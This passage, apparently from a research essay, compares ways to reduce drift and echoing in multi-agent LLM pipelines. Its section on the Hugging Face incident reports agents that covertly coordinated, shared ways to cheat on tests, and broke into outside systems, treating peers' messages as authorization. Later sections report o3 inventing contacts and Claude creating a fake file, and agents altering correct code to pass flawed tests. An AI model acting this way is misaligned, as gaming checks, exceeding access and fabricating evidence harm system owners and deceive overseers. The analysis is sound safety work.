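| Llama 3.3 and a copy | Lost after 69 iterations | None |
| Qwen3 and a copy | Never | 92 |
| Llama 3.2 and a copy | Never | 92 |
| Gemma 3 and a copy | Never | None |
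| DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 | Lost after 21 iterations | None |
| Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Lost after 3 iterations | 9,678 |
| Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Never | 9,730 |
| Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 | Never | 748 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and MiniCPM | Never | 306 |
| Gemma 3 and MiniCPM | Never | 29 |
| Gemma 3 and Gemma 2 | Never | None |

Same-model pairs did slightly better than mixed pairs. One of the five same-model pairs kept a correct program throughout, and none of the seven mixed pairs did. But the successful pair used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters, while the mixed pairs used versions with 7 or 14 billion. The larger model may explain its success, as Basu and colleagues acknowledge.

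Repetition depended more on which models were in the pair than on whether the pair was single-model or mixed. The five most repetitive pairs all included DeepSeek-R1, and only one of them was two copies of the same model. In that pair and in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 pair, the programmer's messages came to match the designer's word for word. The first pair still had its correct program at the end, while the second had lost it long before, so this kind of echoing preserves whatever the agents are repeating, whether or not it is correct.

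All seven mixed pairs drifted into another language, either a programming language other than C or, in a few cases, Mandarin. Only one same-model pair did so, a pair of Gemma 3 copies. The contrast is striking even with so few pairs, but it could come from the particular models rather than from mixing them. Every mixed pair included either Gemma 3, which also drifted when paired with itself, or one of the smaller DeepSeek versions, which Basu and colleagues never tested in a same-model pair.

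Copies of a model with distinct role prompts didn't necessarily start to sound alike. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 pairs, the designer kept proposing improvements and the programmer kept implementing them. All the C code compiled, but none of it was the right program. Agents could evidently work well together on the wrong thing, and a developer who checked only that the code compiled would have missed the problem.

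Three pairs began with a correct program and lost it. In those pairs, the programmer had written the program, and the designer usually started the drift by bringing up a related topic. None of the three recovered the program, and no pair that started without a correct program found one later. Across all the pairs, the conversations spent about as much time on binomial coefficients and on C header files as on Fibonacci programs.

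Much of this probably happened because the agents had no stopping point. After the first few iterations there was little left to do, and the agents filled the time as idle copies of Claude did. Two copies of Gemma 3 ended by telling each other "Goodbye!" and "Farewell!". Whichever model it runs on, a designer whose only job is to make suggestions will keep making them when the program needs none. In the login example, the same mistake would be asking the planner for another brief after the test had passed.

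These results come from one small task, two runs per pair, and models that are now well behind the best. The task was also vague enough that people could disagree about what counts as a correct game. Basu and colleagues intended the work as exploratory, and their results are more useful as examples of how pairs fail than as a ranking.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Far more capable agents drifted from a task in July 2026, when OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws, using fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages in a shared internal service and exchanged ways of cheating on the tests. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, partly to look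 for information about the tests.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the records, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of those involved were instances of one unreleased research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

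Nobody had designed this group as a pipeline, but its agents soon took on roles. Some coordinated the others and assigned work, while others looked for weaknesses or shared tools. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." OpenAI lists four patterns of misbehavior behind the incident, one of which is agents adopting goals from one another.

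Agents treated their peers' actions as a reason to continue and their peers' messages as permission. One agent recognized that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the second agent treated this as authorization, although the third had no more authority than it did. A worker in an ordinary pipeline could make the same mistake by treating the planner's approval as permission for a deletion the user had forbidden.

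Participation also rose fast on July 11, from about 20% of active agents to over 90%, after one of them confirmed that a method of attack worked. This looks like self-reinforcing drift, since each success gave the next agent more reason to join, but the agents were also responding to useful news. A hundred agents that each wanted the same information might all join on learning of a way to get it, even if none of them cared what the others did.

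The agents' reasoning suggests that the news mattered more. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It labeled 97 as interested in how the test was scored and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers, and 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labor. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

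Anderson recommended monitors from a different model family partly because of this incident, but is cautious about how strongly the agents influenced each other. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The messages may have helped such agents justify what they were doing anyway. The group's methods escalated a great deal, but Anderson notes that it never aimed for anything more ambitious than doing well on its tests.

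### What the incident suggests about shared weights

Almost all these agents shared their weights, but they also shared a difficult task, a message board and a history of training, so the incident is not clear support for the reinforcement view. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication grew out of training models to work with other agents on the same task. If that is right, the important question about a replacement model is how its developer trained it to treat other agents' messages, and a model from another company may have had similar training.

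An agent's task explains better than its weights whether it ended up on the board. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched never appeared there, so having the same weights as the attackers was not enough to make an agent join them.

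Copies also disagreed with each other after reading the board. Some refused to take part, and one reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical" and concluded, "We won't." When an agent asked for approval to email a dataset's owner, another agent vetoed it and the first obeyed. These objections rarely changed the course of the attack, but they show that one copy can check another, at least on a particular step.

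After the incident, OpenAI created a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during these tasks. Running the same weights with the system prompt and software of the public ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Only an exceptional replacement model would cut it as much, although a reduction in one company's test may not carry over to agents that are actively persuading each other.

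GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced part of the attack, which shows that a second model could join in. Wijk and colleagues give no separate rate for each model, so it's unclear how readily these agents joined. The two models also came from the same developer and probably shared much of their training. A better test would place agents from several developers in a sealed copy of the same situation. Half of each model's agents would read a board with only the technical news, and the other half would also read that their peers had joined. For each model, the difference in how often the two halves joined would measure the influence of peers.

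Weaker evidence comes from another developer's models. Anderson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Anderson considers that case less serious and suspects that Anthropic trains its models to work together in a similar way. The tendency to coordinate is therefore probably not limited to one set of weights. But both groups consisted mostly or entirely of one company's models, so neither case shows what a mixed group would do.

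The investigation covered too much text for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model related to the agents under review, to analyze about 1,300 records. Most came from the research model and some from Sol itself. The researchers found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable, though they thought better prompts would have helped. Nobody gave the same records to a model from another company, which would have been a rare chance to test whether an unrelated reviewer is less likely to adopt the agent's point of view.

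## Whether outside checks and role design do more than a change of model

OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face attack showed how much the prompt and the surrounding software can matter. An ordinary pipeline is unlikely to gain as much from changing them, but its builder can also keep the same models and change what they read, what they may write and when they stop.

Under the feedback model, such changes might do more than mixing models because a different model's gain may still be too high. Suppose a short program reads the worker's message and passes on only the names of the changed files. Its gain for praise is zero, so the product of the gains is also zero, whichever models write the other messages. But the program doesn't reduce the traits it does pass on. If the worker edits more files each round, the planner still receives a longer list.

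### Test results and tool output

A failed test gives agents information that doesn't depend on how enthusiastically they have described their work. It helps most when the agent can learn from it what to do next. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small models play 50 text adventure games with at most four model calls per game, while ordinary code accepted or rejected each proposal. When rejections included the location of the problem, the value found there and the permitted alternatives, the models' win rates were 42 to 44 percentage points higher than with raw error messages. Most of that gain came from the list of alternatives. Most pipelines will probably gain less, because a failed login test can't list the correct repairs the way a game can list its legal moves.

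Tests can also do harm if a model writes them badly. In *ExecCritic* (2026), the same Qwen agent repaired faulty software with feedback from different sets of tests.

| Source of the tests | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% |
| Qwen | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 65.3% |
| Reference tests, normally hidden from the agent | 69.4% |

A test that a model wrote is only partly an outside check, because the model decided what counts as a pass. According to *TDD-Agent* (2026), an agent may change correct code to satisfy a mistaken test, or discard a valid test to keep faulty code. A stronger model reduces the problem but does not remove it. On a second set of tasks, GPT-5.6 solved 61.6% without tests, 62.3% with generated tests and 73.4% with the reference tests.

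### Drift in sessions full of tool output

Does a steady supply of tool results keep an agent from drifting? Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 long sessions of people working with coding agents. At various points the researchers copied a session, asked the copy something like "What's your favorite programming language?" and then discarded it, so the question couldn't affect later work. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to an assistant's usual manner.

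In one session of 9,643 agent steps, the scores of 17 out of 23 models fell by at least 0.30 relative to the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1's hardly changed. The thousands of tool results in the session evidently did not prevent the shift. Claude had written the agent's side of the session, so models from other developers were partly picking up Claude's manner. The same could happen in a mixed pipeline.

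Across all 57 sessions, however, the shift was present at the first measurement and then declined slightly rather than building up. Its size is uncertain, because the main judge put the average at 0.165 but the averages from five judges differed even in direction. The ranking of the models varied less.

This is drift in style, which matters less than drift from the task. Some older models started adding explanations when told to output a single command, which could break a pipeline that expects a strict format. But real session history also made the agents' next tool calls more accurate when they continued the same task, because it contained file paths and error messages. Since every session involved tools and a person, the study can't show whether the tool results kept the drift from growing.

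A reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back to their usual manner. A message that had the same structure but didn't mention the assistant's identity restored compliance with format instructions just as well, so the interruption may matter more than its wording. Shortening the history did not help; in 169 cases where the software had replaced earlier text with a summary, the average score gap changed by only 0.03.

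### A fresh context for the checker

A checker that starts in a new session doesn't read the worker's reasons for thinking the work is good. This removes one way the worker's confidence could spread to the checker, and it requires only an extra session.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) measured Claude's reviews with F1, a score that falls when a reviewer misses errors or reports false ones. Claude scored 28.6% when it reviewed the work in a fresh session and 27.1% when it reviewed the work once in the session that had produced it, a difference that was not statistically significant. When it reviewed the work a second time in the original session, it scored 21.7%, which was significantly worse than the fresh-session score. The results therefore support avoiding repeated reviews in one session more clearly than they support moving a single review to a fresh session.

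Song later gave the same prompt to reviewers from other model families. GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.0%, none significantly different from Claude's 28.6%. Although their totals were close, Claude scored much higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% to 29.8%) and much lower on documents (24.5% to 40.7%). The comparison may be unfair to Claude, because many of its reviews were in English and the scoring program matched keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors.

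A fresh context also barely changed which errors Claude found. Claude's reviews in a fresh context and in the original session shared about 60% of their findings, roughly as much as two reviews under identical conditions. Reviews by Claude and another model overlapped less. Clearing the context may remove a bias toward defending the work, but it can't add knowledge that the model lacks.

Withholding too much from a checker is also risky. If the login checker receives only the edited files, it won't have the user's instruction not to delete anything outside the auth folder. It should get the user's original request, but not the worker's account of how well the repair went.

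### Working separately before talking

Agents can also write proposals before reading each other's, which stops the first message from setting the direction for the rest. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this with groups of three agents that wrote research proposals. Each group type produced 50 proposals on each of 20 topics. The Vendi score measured their variety, from 1 (all the same) to 50 (nothing in common).

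Groups that began with a round of blind writing started out more varied than groups that simply talked, but the advantage did not reliably last. In a controlled test with copies of DeepSeek-V3, groups of "senior researchers" that read each other's full history from the start ended with a score of 3.13. Groups that wrote blind first ended with 2.67 and scored lower on all 20 topics. For groups of "first-year PhD students", there was no real difference between the two methods (2.24 with full history and 2.20 with blind writing).

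With GPT-5.1, blind writing scored higher than ordinary discussion (2.53 to 1.66), but groups that read the full history scored highest, at 2.82, so isolation can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues conclude that designs which preserve independence consistently produce more variety, which seems too strong given their own controlled test.

The likely weakness of blind writing is that the agents still read each other's work afterward, and whatever made them converge before can do so again. A pipeline that collects separate answers and votes without discussion avoids this. On the logic test run by Yang and colleagues, copies of Qwen and Llama scored much better that way than after a debate. But without discussion, agents can't correct each other, and a planner and a worker can't do their jobs without reading each other's work.

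### Roles, labels and message formats

Job titles alone may make agents sound more alike, even though assigning different roles is meant to keep them distinct. When Chen and colleagues put a leader in charge, the other agents opened with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of sessions and openly disagreed in fewer than 1%. Their figures don't make clear whether a leader also reduces variety. Groups with a leader scored 2.29, but leaderless groups of senior researchers scored 3.09 in one comparison and a calculated 1.66 in another.

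A more mechanical fix is to label the transcript correctly for each agent. Chat models usually receive a conversation as a series of messages, with the other party's labeled "user" and the model's own labeled "assistant". If software gives two agents the same transcript with the same labels, one of them may receive its partner's words labeled as its own and continue in the partner's voice.

*SPASM* stores each message with the name of its speaker. Just before an agent replies, the software relabels the history from that agent's point of view, marking its own messages as "self" and the other agent's as "partner". The words and their order stay the same. The researchers tested this in conversations between a client seeking advice and a responder, using every pairing of three models. With the ordinary transcript, human reviewers found echoing at these rates:

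| Client | With GPT-4o-mini | With DeepSeek-V3.2 | With Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With relabeling, the reviewers found no echoing in any of the nine pairings. A judge model still flagged 3 to 24% of the relabeled conversations, but the reviewers rejected every flag. The paper says in one place that they read all the relabeled conversations and in another that they checked only the flagged ones. If they checked only the flagged ones, they could have missed echoing in the rest.

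This is an impressive result for a change that takes almost no effort, but it fixes a fault in how software presents the history, so a pipeline that already labels messages correctly has little to gain. Relabeling also had much less effect on gradual drift. The researchers periodically asked the client about its concerns, emotions and motivations, and measured how far the answers had moved from its first ones. Relabeling reduced that distance by between 0.006 and 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 2.

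Narrow message formats control what agents pass to each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives the example of an assistant that asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney. In free text, the assistant leaves out the departure airport, and the booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from head office. With a form, the empty airport field makes the booking agent stop and ask.

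A required field for "folders where deletion is allowed" would protect the user's limit in the login example in the same way. It wouldn't protect a limit without a field of its own, and a planner could still enter a wrong guess. The form seems to help by requiring the information, not through its syntax. Ray and Goyal's full feedback worked nearly as well in ordinary prose as in a structured record.

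Fixed procedures and deterministic steps take this further by leaving less for the models to decide. Project Vend's rule that Claudius look up prices before quoting them is one example. Reid and colleagues advise builders to ask first whether a job needs an autonomous agent at all, since a fixed sequence of model calls may be enough. But a fixed procedure repeats any design mistake every time it runs. The choice of checker also matters even when the software is good. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) studied a business agent whose software recomputed its figures, and an agent judging its own work still seemed to do worse than an independent observer.

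### Turn limits and people

A limit on turns stops a loop before it grows much. At a gain of 1.2 per reply, a trait only doubles in four replies. But a limit adds no information. In the experiments with a designer and a programmer, stopping early would have saved several correct programs, but the agents had no evidence that those programs were correct. A limit can also cut off unfinished work, and it does little about a shift that appears at the start, as happened in the coding sessions.

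A person can give agents information they lack, such as the fact that the user never allowed a deletion. Reid and colleagues describe a case where human correction failed. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. The false belief spread among models from different developers, and four agents spent four days looking for the list even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

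The people in that case could comment, but for days nobody stopped the work. A person who reviews the work at a set point needs the power to halt the pipeline or undo its changes, and enough time to do the review. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who face too many requests start approving them by reflex. They suggest capping each person's load and inserting known errors to see whether anyone notices. For the login repair, asking for approval before each deletion makes more sense than asking before each edit.

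### Structure against a change of model

A clean comparison would vary the models and the structure separately in a pipeline with a planner, a worker and a checker, and measure drift over many rounds. None of these studies does that, but five allow a rougher comparison, each starting from a same-model arrangement.

| Measure | Starting point | After a structural change | After a change of model |
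|---|---|---|---|
| Echoing, *SPASM* | 47% | 0% (relabeled history) | 33% (different partner) |
| Repairs solved, *ExecCritic* | 57.3% | 69.4% (reference tests) | 65.3% (tests by GPT-5.6) |
| Logic questions right, eight Llama copies, Yang and colleagues | 35.7% | 52.4% (vote without debate) | 53.2% (mixed group, with debate) |
| Review score, Song | 27.1% | 28.6% (fresh session) | 32.1% (GPT-5.4, also fresh) |
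| Variety of proposals, Chen and colleagues | 2.76 | 2.20 (blind writing first) | 3.40 (three different models) |

The echoing figures are the best evidence, because the researchers tested every pairing with both kinds of history. Echoing averaged 47% across the three same-model pairs and 33% across the six mixed pairs, but Qwen-Plus echoed more with DeepSeek than with its own copy. Relabeling reduced echoing for every pair.

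The comparisons in the other rows are less even. Reference tests are close to an ideal outside check, and most projects don't have them. GPT-5.6 also wrote more reliable tests than Qwen, so its advantage may not come from being a different model. On the logic test, skipping the debate helped the Llama copies almost as much as mixing models did, and doing both added little. Skipping the debate did not help the Mistral copies.

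Mixing models seems to help variety most. Groups of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 beat copies of DeepSeek on 19 of 20 topics, but Chen and colleagues didn't test copies of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, which may be more varied to begin with. In an earlier run with only five topics, though, the benefit depended on the type of team. Mixing raised variety by 34% in teams of experts from different fields, by 15% in teams with a leader, and not at all among the PhD students. That run may have understated all three effects because it had half as many proposals per topic, which tends to lower the variety score.

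Evidence from two other studies is mixed. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found that groups of copies of one model did better by deliberating than by simply voting, but their gains leveled off sooner than those of mixed groups. In *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (2026), mixed groups had livelier discussions than copies of Qwen3, but the agents' behavior still depended mainly on the rules they received.

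Reid and colleagues recommend both kinds of remedy. They advise organizations to find out which agents share a base model, training data or prompts, and to consider diversifying, especially where one model judges another. After the AI Village case they call diversity a "real but limited barrier", but they rank structured handoffs among the most effective measures available. They give no effect sizes for either, so this ranking is a judgment. They also cite a study of a planner, executor and critic in which a flawed first plan was the largest predictor of failure, which suggests checking the plan before considering which model reads it.

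### What a test leaves out

People who favor mixing models reply, with good reason, that a test catches only what somebody thought to test, and that copies of one model may misread the task in the same way. If the planner, the worker and the test writer all take "a space in the password" to mean a space in the middle, the repair may pass every test and still fail for a password that ends with a space. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes the general argument that a program and its tests can match each other without matching what the user wanted.

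In *TDD-Agent*, most of the failed programs had passed the agent's own tests. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran each suite on a correct program written by a person and on incorrect programs written by the same model.

| Author of the tests | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed the model's own wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
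| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% |

Fable 5's test suites rarely caught its own mistakes but often failed correct programs, as we would expect if its tests and programs shared a misreading of the specification. However, the 13% figure comes from only seven projects, and the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 29%. Some correct programs may also have failed because the specification left a detail open and the tests settled it differently.

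Hiding the code from the agent that writes the tests fixes part of the problem, because that agent can't copy the code's mistakes. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that models detect significantly fewer faults when they write tests after faulty code than when they write them independently. *Who Verifies the Builder?* expects separate contexts to help for the same reason, but notes that two copies of a model could still independently make the same misreading. It leaves open whether the tests also need a different model.

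A second model is more worth trying here than in most other roles, because the test writer needs to think of cases that the worker didn't. It may still miss them, since strong models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that once a system can run its checks, the main failures come from gaps between the task and its formal specification. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) found that getting the specification right still takes a person. In the login example, only the user can say whether "delete nothing outside the auth folder" also rules out moving a file. Once the user has answered, a few lines of ordinary code can compare the folders before and after the repair.
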